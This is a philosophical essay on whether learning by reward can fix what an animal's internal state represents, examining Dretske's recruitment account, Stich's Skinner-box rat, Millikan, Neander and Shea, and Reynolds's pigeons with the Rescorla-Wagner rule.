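# Indeterminacy Problems for Content Acquired Through Reinforcement History

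## How learning by reward might give an internal state its content

The content of an internal state is what the state represents. The belief that it is raining, for example, is about the weather, and the weather determines whether it is true. Many philosophers think such states are physical, such as patterns of neural activity, and want to explain how a physical thing can represent anything. Teleosemantic theories explain this in terms of function, in roughly the sense that the heart's function is to pump blood. Some of them allow functions to arise from learning as well as from evolution, so on these theories an animal that learns to find food by responding to a sign could, within its lifetime, acquire a state that represents something new.

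Whatever brings a reward usually has many properties. A ripe berry is red and round, grows on one kind of bush, and affects an animal's brain only through light and the eye. The animal's history of rewards may therefore fit several accounts of what its new state represents. Philosophers call this an indeterminacy problem, and it comes in forms that are easy to confuse.

### What a theory of content has to deliver

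Whether a belief is true or false, or a perception accurate or illusory, depends on its content. The belief that today is sunny can be true while the belief that today is hot is false, because the two beliefs represent different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), many philosophers also regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representation. A state misrepresents when it occurs but what it represents is not the case.

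Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, ties this to explanation. Wrongly thinking that it is not yet eight o'clock can explain why someone misses a train, but only if the thought is about the time and not about everything else the person deals with. A theory of content must therefore give states definite contents and allow for error. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, points out that if it is unclear what a state represents, it may also be unclear whether the state is misrepresenting.

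The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. On this crude causal theory, a state represents that a cat is present if and only if the presence of a cat is what always causes the state. Suppose Joan has a state that cats usually cause, and one day a small fox causes it. We would naturally say that Joan has mistaken the fox for a cat, but on the crude theory she has made no mistake. Because the fox also caused the state, the state's content has to be something like "a cat or a small fox", which is true of the fox. Every further mistake would widen the content in the same way.

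Many things can cause a mental state without being what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists a dose of LSD and an electrode in the brain as examples. A better theory has to separate the causes that fix a state's content from those that merely trigger the state, without assuming in advance what the state means.

### Functions that come from learning

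Function seems to offer a way to draw that line, because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Most teleosemantic theorists explain this by history. They hold that a thing's function is the effect that explains, through past selection, why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

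Larry Wright gave a very general definition of this kind in 1973, which Shea discusses. F is a function of S if F is a consequence of S's being there, and S is there because it does F. The definition doesn't mention genes, so it applies equally well to a habit that persists because it was rewarded. In one of Shea's examples, a person in an experiment learns to press a particular key when a certain image appears, for points that will later be exchanged for money. The person now has the habit because pressing the key earned points in the past.

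Wright's definition of function is too broad. If a gas hose leaks and the gas poisons anyone who comes near enough to mend it, the leak persists because of its own effects, but nobody wants to say it has a function. Shea's remedy is to list the processes that can give something a function, including natural selection and learning from feedback.

Teleosemantic theorists turned to learning because evolution is too slow to explain much of what animals and people represent. Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, argue that natural selection might explain how owls represent voles, which they have hunted for a very long time, but cannot explain in the same way how anyone represents a traffic light. Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, suggested that a learned state can derive its function from the evolved mechanism that produced it. Shea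 accepts this for some cases, such as an infant learning to recognise a face, but notes that a general-purpose learning mechanism passes on only the very general function of tracking something useful. Learning from reward can give a state a much more specific function, even when the resulting behaviour does nothing to keep the animal alive. On Shea's account, for example, a rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its own brain acquires a new function.

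Garson and Papineau use a deliberately simplified model to describe how this might happen among neurons. One neuron in a rat responds to red things and another to blue things, and both connect to a third neuron that triggers feeding. In the rat's new surroundings, the red things are edible and the blue things are not. Feeding brings food when the "red" connection is active but not when the "blue" one is, so the "red" connection survives and the "blue" one disappears. The surviving connection has the function of causing feeding, because that effect explains why it outlasted the other.

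Kingsbury objected in 2008 that selection needs things that reproduce, and connections between neurons do not copy themselves. Garson and Papineau agree that they don't, but reply that a thing has a function if it outlasts a rival because of some effect it has. That seems right, because the notion of function is meant to explain why a thing is there and to allow that it can fail. The effect still explains why the thing is there, and the thing can still fail to produce it later.

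### Dretske's account of recruitment

Fred Dretske developed an influential version of the idea in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). It is based on indication, which Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, describe as a strong correlation between two states of affairs. Dretske's definition is stricter. It requires that, given the indicator and certain fixed background conditions, the probability that the indicated condition holds is one.

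Indication cannot be wrong. If there is no fire, the smoke did not indicate fire. Lockery and Stich also call indication "promiscuous", because one state can indicate many conditions. An unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year, and if the tree stood in dry country, the same ring may also indicate that rainfall was high that year. Indication alone therefore leaves no room for error and gives a state no definite content. Dretske adds function to solve this. On his account, a state represents a condition when it has the function of indicating that condition. A thermostat's metal strip gets this function from an engineer, who wired it in because its curvature indicates the temperature. Animals have no engineer, but Dretske argues that learning can give their internal states such functions.

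In an invented example, a farmer sometimes leaves a yellow bucket of grain, some of it for a hen, by the gate of a yard in the morning. The presence of the bucket is condition F. The hen's visual system enters state C whenever the bucket is there, but at first C doesn't influence where the hen goes. Running to the gate, movement M, brings grain when F holds and nothing on other mornings. (A rule by which reward depends on circumstances and behaviour is a reinforcement contingency.) Eventually the hen happens to run to the gate on a morning when the bucket is there, and eats. After a number of such mornings, C begins to cause M.

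M could have become attached to any of the hen's many other internal states. It became attached to C because C occurs when the bucket is there, which is when running is rewarded. Dretske says that learning recruits C as a cause of M because C indicates F. Being recruited for this reason gives C the function of indicating F, and so C comes to represent F. If C later occurs on a morning when there is no bucket, it fails to perform its function and misrepresents. Dretske counts such a state as a belief, or at least a primitive one.

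This rests on a distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Lockery and Stich illustrate it with a friend's garage door that opens as the day gets warmer. The warmth bends a strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. The rise in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the reason the system is arranged so that this trigger has this effect. In this case, it explains why the thermostat is connected to the garage door and not to the furnace. The friend might have wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or might have done it as a joke. Dretske's *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* uses the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

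In the hen, light from the bucket triggers this morning's run, and a physiologist could trace the process from eye to leg without mentioning what C represents. But C leads to running at all because it indicated F on earlier mornings, and Dretske thinks this link between C and running is what content helps explain.

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objects that C acquires its content too late for that content to explain why C causes M. C already causes M by the time it has the function of indicating F, so the function cannot explain the connection. The explanation is that C indicated F earlier, before it represented anything. This is a serious objection to Dretske's account of why animals act as they do, but it does much less damage to the claim that learning gives C a content. Learning could still be the source of that content even if the content doesn't explain what Dretske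 thinks it does.

Learning recruited C because C indicated the bucket, and the word "because" raises the greater difficulty about content. C also indicated many other things on the same mornings, and Stich, for one, doubted that the notion of function could pick out just one of them.

### Three problems in one learning history

The bucket was yellow and round. On every rewarded morning there was something yellow and something round at the gate, and neither ever appeared there without the other, so C indicated both equally well. The history therefore doesn't settle whether learning recruited C because it indicated something yellow or because it indicated something round. This is an example of the coextension problem, which arises when several properties were present on exactly the same rewarded occasions. Jerry Fodor pressed a version of it against evolutionary accounts in 1990, using the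 example of a frog that snaps at flies. If everything small, dark and moving near the frog is a fly, and every fly is small, dark and moving, then snapping at small, dark, moving things is exactly as useful as snapping at flies.

Suppose that one foggy morning, well after the learning, a neighbour in a yellow raincoat stands at the gate. C occurs, the hen runs, and there is no grain. The hen seems to have mistaken the raincoat for the bucket. But if everything that triggers C counts towards its content, then C means "bucket or raincoat" and was correct. This is the disjunction problem, as in the example of Joan's fox. Here the candidate contents are not always true together, because the raincoat appeared without the bucket. There was also no reward, so we need to explain why that morning should not count towards what C means. Counting only rewarded mornings is not quite enough, because "there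 is a bucket or a raincoat at the gate" was true on all of those too.

The distality problem is the question of which link in the causal chain from the bucket to C is the one C represents. The bucket reflects light, the light makes a pattern on the hen's retina, and the pattern leads to C. All these links were present whenever the hen got grain, and C correlates with each of them, often more closely with the proximal ones (those near the senses) than with the distal bucket. If C represents the pattern on the retina, and the raincoat in the fog produced the same pattern, then the hen made no error that morning. Dretske had recognised this difficulty by 1986, when he proposed an answer based on an animal's ability to keep learning new routes to the same thing.

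Shea treats all three as versions of one general problem about determinacy, and each does threaten both definite content and the possibility of error. They are still different problems, because a change that removes one can leave the others in place. For example, if the hen only ever saw the gate from nearby and in good light, raincoats, the stray cause, would never trigger C. But the bucket would still be both yellow and round, and the hen would still see it by way of its retina.

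Or suppose that during learning the farmer had sometimes put out yellow boxes without grain. Reward would then have gone with round yellow things, not with yellow things in general. But the round things would still have reached the hen's brain through the retina, and a round yellow hat in the fog might still have set the state off. Establishing that C represents something in the yard and not something in the eye would not settle which of the bucket's properties it represents, because the bucket has both a colour and a shape.

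### What the history fixes and what an observer can find out

An observer can give the hen a probe test, a trial after learning that separates properties that had always gone together. The observer puts a round green bucket at one end of the yard and a square yellow box at the other, and watches where the hen goes. If it runs to the box, that is good evidence that colour matters more than shape in triggering the running.

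Shea separates the practical question of how anyone can tell what C represents from the metaphysical question of what makes C represent one thing and not another. The hen's history might fix a definite content that nobody can now discover, because no one was watching while she learned. Someone might instead have a complete record of every morning, down to the light on the retina and the activity of each neuron, and it would still not settle whether C represents "yellow" or "round". There would then be no more evidence about the past to collect. Choosing one description of C's function would not help either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks about Fodor's frog, a theory has not explained a content in natural terms if that content depends on how people choose to describe a function.

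The probe test also does not settle what the hen's internal state represents. The hen's choice shows what its behaviour is sensitive to now. If its behaviour was sensitive to the same thing during learning, the choice is also evidence about the history. But the hen would run to an empty yellow box whether its state correctly represented something yellow or mistakenly represented a bucket of grain. Philosophers have made several proposals for deciding between such readings, and the eight cases that follow test them.

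## The rat that presses a bar when a light comes on

A Skinner box is a cage with a bar for an animal to press and a dispenser that drops food. Stich imagined one in which the experimenter closes a switch, A, that lights a bulb in the box and also closes a second switch, B. B connects the bar to the dispenser, so a press brings a piece of Rat Chow only while B is closed. After the usual training, a hungry rat presses the bar as soon as the light comes on.

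On Dretske's account, some internal state of the rat, C, indicates that the light is on, and learning has recruited C as a cause of pressing. Stich agrees that the most intuitive answer is that C now represents the light, but he doubts that Dretske is entitled to it, because C also indicates that the lab has electric power, that the city's grid is working, that the experimenter is in the lab, that switch A is closed, that switch B is closed, that a press will bring Rat Chow, and that a press will bring food. Stich thinks it is fairly clear that C does not have the function of indicating the state of the power grid, but he has no idea how to choose among several of the others. He points out that Dretske relies on an intuitive grasp of "function" and never analyses it.

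The items on this list are causally related to C in different ways. Switch A turns on the light, and the light produces C through the eye, so choosing between A and the light is a distality problem. Switch A also closes switch B, which is on a side branch and has no effect on the rat's eye. Choosing between the light and the armed bar is a coextension problem, because both were present on the same rewarded occasions. Choosing between Rat Chow and food is also a coextension problem, because the only food that ever came out was Rat Chow.

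In case the box seems contrived, Stich adds the example of a dog called Fido. Fido's master, Clyde, is usually kind, but occasionally he comes home drunk, fumbles with the door lock, and beats the dog. After some painful evenings, Fido hides in the basement whenever he hears the fumbling. His new state indicates that a certain sound is occurring, that Clyde is fumbling with the lock, that Clyde is drunk, that Clyde is in a nasty mood, and that Fido will get a beating unless he hides. The causal pattern is much the same as in the box. Drunkenness plays the role of switch A, causing both the sound that reaches Fido's brain and the nasty mood that leads Clyde to beat him.

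### What the reward depended on

A defender of Dretske might say that Stich has ignored how specific the reinforcement contingency is. Food arrived under one condition and not under others, so perhaps C represents whichever condition determined whether food arrived. We can test this proposal with some invented figures.

Suppose the training consists of 200 trials, with the light on in 100 of them, and that the rat presses once on every trial. A simple measure of how strongly reward depends on a condition is the chance of food when the condition holds minus the chance when it does not. In Stich's box the bar is armed on all of the light trials and none of the dark ones, so a press brings food on every light trial and on no dark trial. The measure is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 for both the light and the armed bar. To separate the two, we would need trials with the light on and the bar unarmed, or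 the reverse, and there are none.

These figures do give a reason to drop some of Stich's candidates. The grid was working on all 200 trials, and presumably the experimenter was in the lab for all of them, but only half the trials brought a reward. So neither factor made the difference between a rewarded press and an unrewarded one.

Now suppose the wiring comes loose. Switch A still lights the bulb every time, but switch B sometimes sticks open and sometimes closes by itself. The bar is armed on 80 of the 100 light trials and 20 of the 100 dark ones. C, which depends on the rat's eye, still occurs on every light trial and no dark trials.

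| Condition | Number of trials | Chance that a press brings food | Chance that C occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 100 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Light off | 100 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bar armed | 100 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Bar not armed | 100 | 0 | 0.2 |

Reward's dependence on the light has fallen to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while its dependence on the armed bar is still 1. We can also hold one condition fixed and vary the other. On the 100 trials with an armed bar, a press brought food every time, whether the light was on (80 trials) or off (20). Once we know the position of switch B, knowing whether the light was on doesn't help us predict food. On the 100 trials with the light on, a press brought food on the 80 when switch B had armed the bar and on none of the other 20.

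The figures are reversed for C, whose dependence is 1 on the light and 0.6 on the armed bar. Once we know whether the light is on, knowing about switch B doesn't help us predict C any further. So the rat's state followed the light, even though reward followed the switch.

This was already true, in a way, before the wiring came loose. If someone had unscrewed the bulb in Stich's original box and closed switch A, a press would still have brought food. If someone had cut the wire to B instead, the light would have come on and a press would have brought nothing. In setting out Dretske's theory, Lockery and Stich describe the reward as causally contingent on the light's being on. That isn't quite right for the box with two switches, where the reward was causally contingent on B and the light was a sign of B. We can't distinguish the light from the armed bar using the record of trials, but we can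 by looking at what caused the reward.

The specificity of the contingency therefore helps to narrow the candidates, but it favours switch B over the light, and the light was supposed to be the intuitive answer. It can also favour another condition over switch B. Suppose the dispenser jams on 5 of the 100 trials with an armed bar. Reward's dependence on B drops to 0.95, since 95 of those presses bring food and none of the others do. Its dependence on the last condition on Stich's list, that pressing the bar will produce food, stays at 1. It would stay at 1 in any box, because that condition holds by definition whenever a press would succeed. If we always chose the condition on which reward depended most strongly, we would get the same answer for every rat and learn very little about the rat's surroundings. We also couldn't separate food from Rat Chow this way without trials on which the bar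 delivered some other food. That problem leads to the question of what an animal represents its reward as, which the rat that works for sweet water raises more directly.

The box is simpler than most learning situations in that the rat has only one sign to go by. When several signs are available, they compete for control of the animal's behaviour, as with the pigeon in the next case.

### Dretske's reply, and reward that comes only sometimes

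Dretske replied to Stich in 1990. In a companion objection about birds and butterflies, Stich asked how reliable a correlation has to be to count as indication. Richardson (1996) reports in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* that Dretske insisted on perfect reliability, which his definition of indication requires.

In the loose box, the bar was armed on only 80 of the 100 occasions when C occurred, so by Dretske's standard C indicated that the light was on but not that the bar was armed. Learning cannot have recruited C to indicate something it never indicated, which rules out both "the bar is armed" and "pressing will produce food" as its content. The light and the closing of switch A remain candidates. Dretske thus gets close to the intuitive answer for the loose box, but not for Stich's original box, where C guaranteed an armed bar as surely as it guaranteed the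 light.

The resulting explanation is also odd. The fact that C indicated the light can't fully explain why C came to cause pressing in the loose box, since the light did nothing to produce food. We have to add that the light usually went with an armed bar. This added fact is a good part of the explanation, but it concerns a correlation too weak to count as indication.

Richardson objects more generally that nothing in nature is perfectly reliable. A reflection from the lab window might set off C with the bulb dark, and then C would not indicate even the light. If Dretske means only that the chance of a false alarm must be negligible, we need to know how small is negligible, which is what Stich had asked. Dretske conceded that he had no principled answer, and said in his defence that the difficulty "bedevils many areas of philosophy". Richardson proposes to analyse functions so that each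 includes a tolerated range, as one might specify a muscle's function by the range of forces with which it contracts. This could tell us how often an indicator may go wrong and still do its job, but it seems to presuppose that we know what the job is, which we do not in the rat's case.

The loose box is also an example of partial reward, since some presses made while the light was on brought no food. A year earlier, Lockery and Stich had raised a problem about partial reward, using a rat whose presses bring food only when the light is on, but not every time it is on. Dretske holds that C represents the condition whose indication explains why C causes pressing. Lockery and Stich argue that this condition must be the class of flashes on which a press brought food, because only those flashes contributed to the learning. They find this absurd, because the rat has surely learned about the light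 in all its flashes, and if C represented only the rewarded ones, we could not explain why the rat keeps pressing on the others.

If C represents that pressing will be rewarded, then C is false on an unrewarded flash, but that false belief would still explain why the rat presses. People put coins into broken vending machines for the same reason. The point about persistence is therefore weaker than it looks, though it does show that C would often be false on this reading. In the loose box, C would be false on 20 of the 100 occasions when it occurred during the training that gave it its content. If only one flash in twenty were rewarded, it would be false 95 per cent of the time.

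If C represents only that pressing will probably bring food, whether that content is true on every light trial depends on what the chance of food is relative to, and the learning history does not settle this. In the loose box, the chance relative to the light was 0.8 with the light on and 0.2 with it off, so the content would be true on every light trial, rewarded or not. Relative to switch B, the chance of food on any trial was either 1 or 0, so the content would be false on the unrewarded light trials.

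Lockery and Stich have a second reason for thinking that C represents every flash, which is that the mechanism that triggers C responds the same way to rewarded and unrewarded flashes. The experimenter can tell them apart by looking at the switches, but the rat cannot see any difference. Lockery and Stich recognize that this reasoning brings back the disjunction problem. If C represents whatever its triggering mechanism fails to distinguish, then it also represents the reflection from the window, and it can never be wrong. So Dretske can tie content to reward, which means C represents a class of flashes that the rat cannot pick out, or he can tie it to the triggering of C, which rules out error.

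Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concluded that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation and function fails, though he thought parts of the failure pointed towards a better theory. Later philosophers mostly developed one idea or the other.

### What the press needed and what the eye detects

Ruth Millikan starts from how an animal uses a state. In *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics* (1991), she counts both her own theory and Dretske's as teleological, but hers relies much less on indication. It distinguishes a producer, which makes a signal, from a consumer, which acts on it. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with monkeys that have different alarm calls for different predators. They run into trees when they hear the leopard call and look up when they hear the eagle call. The consumer fixes the content, because each call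 represents the circumstance in which the listeners' response would help them survive.

Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* explains how Millikan's theory selects a condition. We take the occasions on which the consumer succeeded, hold the signal's presence fixed, and ask what else the consumer needed in order to succeed. We exclude background conditions such as gravity, and anything that mattered only because it helped produce the signal. For example, a dragonfly's hunting neurons fire when a mosquito casts a certain pattern of light on its retina. Once they have fired, the dragonfly's success still depends on a mosquito being there, but no longer on the pattern.

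In the rat, the consumer is whatever turns C into a press. Once C has occurred, a press succeeds if the bar is armed. The light mattered only because it produced C. So on this success-based answer, C represents that the bar is armed, or something close to it, and C is false on the 20 light trials when B had stuck open. The power grid is a background condition, which gives a principled reason for a verdict that Stich reached by intuition. By the same reasoning, Fido's state represents that Clyde is dangerous, so Fido is mistaken if he hides when Clyde comes home sober and fumbles with the lock because his fingers are numb with cold.

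Lockery and Stich would object that the rat cannot tell an armed bar from an unarmed one. A success-based theorist can accept this but deny that it matters, as Millikan's followers generally do for animals that cannot tell prey from lookalikes. On this view, a state need not track its content well, so long as its usefulness depended on the occasions when it was correct.

Artiga thinks that Millikan's method excludes causes too close to the senses but does not resolve a second kind of indeterminacy. Many properties of the mosquito helped make the dragonfly's capture worthwhile, such as being nutritious, small enough to catch and free of poison, and a causal explanation could properly mention any of them. Similarly, there seem to be three fair descriptions of what had to be true for the rat's press to succeed: that B was closed, that pressing would bring Rat Chow, and that pressing would bring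 food.

Karen Neander ties content to the producer instead. As Shea describes her view, a state represents the objects and properties the animal is causally sensitive to, and it cannot represent differences the animal cannot detect. One of her arguments is that a frog's detection mechanism has not malfunctioned when the frog snaps at a small black pellet, so the mechanism has made no mistake. Her later work draws on research into how toads recognise prey, specifically which features of a moving object set off their response.

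On this detector-based answer, C represents the light. The rat's visual system performed its function on all 100 light trials, including the 20 on which the rat got nothing. Error is still possible, but only through a fault in the rat, such as a damaged neuron that fires in the dark. Likewise, Fido's state represents the sound of fumbling, and he is right about it even on the night when Clyde is sober.

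The detector-based answer matches what most people would say about the rat, but it faces two difficulties. First, the pattern on the rat's retina sets off C at least as reliably as the light does, and Shea notes that Neander has to add a special principle so that C represents something in the world rather than the retinal pattern. Second, the rat's visual system could presumably respond to a light before the rat entered the box, because of evolution and earlier experience. If C represents the light because of what the visual system has the function of detecting, C may well have represented the light from the start. Training would then explain why the rat presses when it sees the light, but would contribute nothing to the content of what it sees. The detector-based answer may be correct about this rat, but if so, the rat is no longer an example of content that comes from reward.

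### Shea's account of the learned function

Shea's theory brings functions and correlations back together and specifies how they must fit. The functions are what Shea calls task functions, and they belong to the behaviour of the whole animal. An outcome is a task function if the animal produces it robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances, and if some process has stabilised it. (A designer can also give a machine such a function, but Shea sets that aside.) Shea counts natural selection, learning with feedback and the survival of the individual as stabilising processes. Learning alone is enough, as with the rat that presses a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain.

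Shea also requires that the outcome contribute directly to its own stabilisation. When a macaque reaches for a grape, the arm movement and getting the grape both help explain why the macaque keeps reaching, but the movement helps only because it gets the macaque the grape. For the rat, then, the task function is getting food, and pressing the bar is a means to it.

Next we ask how the rat performs this function. C correlates with many conditions, because Shea counts C as correlating with any condition it makes more probable. In the loose box, C therefore correlates with the armed bar as well as with the light. The correlation that fixes the content is the one that plays an unmediated role in explaining the rat's success. A correlation with one condition plays a mediated role if the explanation must also mention that condition's correlation with another. Shea illustrates this with a small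 robot that drives along a bench to a power source. One of its components correlates with its position. If a lamp shines from one end of the bench, the component also correlates with the brightness of the light where the robot stands. Brightness helps to explain how the robot reaches the power source, but only if we add that brightness correlates with position, so the component represents position.

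The light in Stich's box corresponds to the lamp. C's correlation with the light explains how the rat gets food only if we add that the light goes with an armed bar, whereas C's correlation with an armed bar explains it without that addition. Shea's account therefore agrees with the success-based answer, and for a reason that shows what was odd in Dretske's. It reaches this result without the loose wiring, because causal explanation can separate conditions that always occur together. Against Fodor's argument about frogs, Shea replies that a fly's being small and black never did a frog any good, even if every fly it ate was small and black. The same reply applies to the rat, since the light never fed it.

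Shea supplements the definition with a practical test, in which we imagine strengthening or weakening each correlation and see which change most affects the animal's success. Suppose the rat in the loose box is now fully trained and presses only when C occurs, but its poor eyesight means that C matches the light imperfectly. If we perfected the match between C and the light, the rat would get food on 80 of the 200 trials. If we perfected the match between C and the armed bar, it would get food on 100 and waste no presses, so the test favours the armed bar. Shea treats this result as fallible evidence, because what C represents depends on the explanation of the rat's success and not on the arithmetic.

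A closed switch B leads to food only because it lets a press work the dispenser. If that counts as a further correlation, the only wholly unmediated candidate is that pressing will bring food. But Shea also rules out contents that merely restate the animal's success. He denies that the frog's state represents "something that will promote fitness", because this repeats the fact that the frog did well without explaining how. "Pressing will bring food" comes close to doing the same. The demand for an unmediated correlation favours contents near the end of Stich's list, while the ban on restating success favours earlier ones. The content is probably something like "the bar is armed" or "food is available at the bar", with no sharp reason to prefer one wording.

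This would not trouble Shea. He says the robot's state is indeterminate between representing the location of a power source and the location of something worth reaching, because nothing in the life of so simple a system depends on the difference. The distinction between food and Rat Chow looks similar, at least for a rat that has only ever used the bar to get one sort of pellet. Whether we accept this depends on what we want from a theory of content. Stich was asking whether Dretske's theory could support beliefs with the fine-grained contents that the philosophical tradition requires. Shea excludes beliefs and desires from his theory and aims only to explain simpler states, for which he thinks we should expect some indeterminacy.

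Shea can also accommodate the intuition that the rat represents the light. Dretske's story has a single state between the eye and the paw, but real brains have many. Shea discusses a computer model, ALCOVE, that learns to sort objects into two boxes. Its first layer responds to visible features, its middle layer to individual objects, and its last layer to the category that decides which box an object goes in. Shea gives each layer a different content, because saying that every layer represents the category, some of them badly, would miss how the network does the sorting. If the rat has one state that responds to brightness, which it uses for many purposes, and a later state that combines whatever bears on pressing, the same reasoning suggests that the earlier state represents the light and the later one represents that pressing the bar will bring a reward. Millikan's answer and Neander's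 would then each be right about a different state, and Stich's question about C would partly be a question about which state he had in mind.

### Objections to Shea

In *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, Sánchez argues that the two halves of Shea's theory, correlation and stabilisation, do not help each other in the way Shea needs. If content depends on both together, each should settle something that the other leaves open. Sánchez imagines a creature that comes into existence by accident, with a state that correlates both with apples and with red spherical objects. The creature then learns, through reward, to catch things. As far as Sánchez can see, it has become a catcher of apples or red spherical objects, and the reward has not reduced the ambiguity.

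This objection does not seem to succeed when the choice is between the light and the armed bar. We can say that the rat's task function is to get food without first deciding what C represents, and the causes of the food then favour the armed bar. The objection has more force against the remaining candidates. If we ask whether C represents that food is available or that Rat Chow is available, the task function does not settle the question, because we can also doubt whether that function is to get food or to get Rat Chow.

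Sánchez also challenges Shea on robustness. Shea says that a plant that closes its flowers only in response to a drop in temperature has no task function, because it responds to only one input. If the plant is also sensitive to light, closing its flowers becomes a very simple task function. Taken strictly, this implies that the state of Stich's rat, which responds to one bulb, might represent nothing unless the rat also responded to a second input, such as a buzzer. Shea replies to Sánchez that robustness comes in degrees, with no bright line. The rat would then have a modest degree of robustness, since it can reach the bar from any corner of the box, but Sánchez doubts that a matter of degree can decide which systems have representations.

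Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, rejects Shea and Millikan's shared starting point that content is what explains successful behaviour. Rupert thinks cognitive science sets out to explain why behaviour departs from what chance would produce, and that calling some of the results successes adds nothing to the explanation. For example, people asked to list pieces of furniture are more likely to write "lamp" after a subliminal glimpse of the word "stamp". Psychologists explain this by appealing to representations, although writing "lamp" is neither a success nor a failure.

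The trained rat in the loose box presses on all 100 light trials and on none of the dark ones. It wastes 20 presses when the bar is dead and sits idle on 20 dark trials when pressing would have brought food. If we want to explain the pattern of pressing, a state that represents the light accounts for it completely, and the position of switch B adds nothing. We need switch B when we ask why pressing at the light was worth learning, or why the rat wastes effort on some trials and misses food on others. Shea thinks a theory of content has to answer questions like these, and he objects to Neander's contents because they explain failure badly. Someone who agrees with Rupert can use the history of the box to answer them instead, and then has much less reason to say that the rat represents anything about the bar.

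## The pigeon rewarded for pecking a triangle on red

The rat had only one sign to go by, but in *Attention in the Pigeon* (1961), the psychologist George Reynolds gave two pigeons a sign with two parts. Each bird faced a key, a small disc it could peck, with pictures projected onto it from behind. For three minutes at a time, the key showed a white triangle on a red background. During these periods, food became available at unpredictable times, three minutes apart on average, and the next peck collected it. During other three-minute periods, the key showed a white circle on a green background, and pecking brought nothing.

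After six sessions, Reynolds stopped the food and showed the birds each shape on a black background and each colour with no shape on it. Vila and Monroy (2015), in *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años*, report that one bird pecked more at the triangle and the other pecked more at red. Both pecked little at the circle or at green, and the bird that followed colour did not peck at either shape.

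This experiment is an almost pure case of the coextension problem. *Multiple feature use in pigeons' category discrimination* lists it among those in which several properties each predict reward perfectly. The reward contingency was as specific to red as it was to the triangle.

If the contingency alone fixes what a learned state represents, the two birds' states must have had the same content, because the birds had the same contingency. This view is false if each bird's state represented the property that controlled its pecking, since those properties differed. A defender could reply that both states represented something else, for instance that pecking the key would now be rewarded, and that the birds merely recognised this by different marks, as two people might recognise the same bus, one by its number and the other by its colour. This reply is coherent, and the success-based accounts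 of the rat lead naturally to it. But the contingency alone cannot have made one state represent red and the other represent the triangle.

### How much rests on two birds

Reynolds used only two pigeons, and Vila and Monroy note that the few direct replications disagree with his results. Farthing and Hearst (1970) found that colour gained more control than shape, and Kendall and Mills (1979) also found more pecking at colour. Wilkie and Mason (1976) trained birds on a compound of shape and colour, then measured how fast the birds learned a discrimination with each part separately. By this measure, both parts had gained some control. A bird that ignores the triangle in Reynolds's test may therefore still have learned something about it.

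There is better evidence for the general finding that birds with similar training end up relying on different cues. Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026), in *Focused and distributed*, trained six pigeons to sort patterns of five coloured discs into two categories. One disc was a perfect guide to the category and the other four were imperfect. All six birds reached 90 per cent correct, the fastest in 5 days and the slowest in 36. The researchers then showed the birds altered patterns and fitted a model to their choices to estimate how each bird divided its attention, on a scale from 0 (all on one disc) to 1 (spread evenly over all five). The scores ran from 0 to 0.87. One pigeon relied entirely on the perfect guide, while others used several discs.

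Only two birds saw any one set of patterns, so differences in the colours and their positions may explain some of this variety. But these pigeons differed even though one property predicted reward better than the rest, so it would be surprising if pigeons agreed when two properties predicted it equally well, as in Reynolds's experiment.

### How cues compete

Psychologists have a standard rule for how several cues share out what an animal learns. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published it in 1972 to describe Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. Applying it to key-pecking is a simplification, but it shows how one of two equally good cues could come out ahead. On each trial, the strength of every cue that is present changes by

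ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

- Vᵢ is the associative strength of cue i, roughly how strongly the animal expects the reward on the basis of that cue, and ΔVᵢ is the change in it on this trial.
- αᵢ is the salience of cue i, or how noticeable it is to this animal.
- β is a learning rate that depends on the reward.
- λ is the most strength the reward can support. We can set it at 1 when food comes and 0 when it does not.
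- ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, and so the animal's overall expectation.

The bracketed term is the prediction error, the difference between what the animal got and what it expected. All the cues on a trial share one error. As Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) explain, two cues trained together both contribute to the prediction, so the error shrinks faster and each cue gains less associative strength than it would alone.

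Suppose a bird notices red more readily than the triangle, so that αβ is 0.3 for red and 0.1 for the triangle. Both cues start with zero associative strength, and the bird gets food on every trial.

| Trial | Error before learning | Red afterwards | Triangle afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.588 | 0.196 | 0.784 |
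| After many | close to 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

Red gains three times as much associative strength as the triangle on every trial, so it ends with three quarters of the total. If the bird had seen the triangle without red, the triangle's strength would have risen slowly to 1. Psychologists call red's effect on the triangle overshadowing. The circle and green stay at zero because the bird expects no reward from them and gets none.

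If we swap the two rates, we get the other bird's result, with 0.75 for the triangle and 0.25 for red. The rule can therefore describe both of Reynolds's pigeons, but only if we assign them different saliences, and it doesn't explain why the saliences should differ. It also predicts a split of three to one, whereas the colour bird's pecking in the test was all or nothing. We could add that a strength of 0.25 is too weak to produce a peck. That would fit Wilkie and Mason's result rather well, since such a strength might still speed up later learning.

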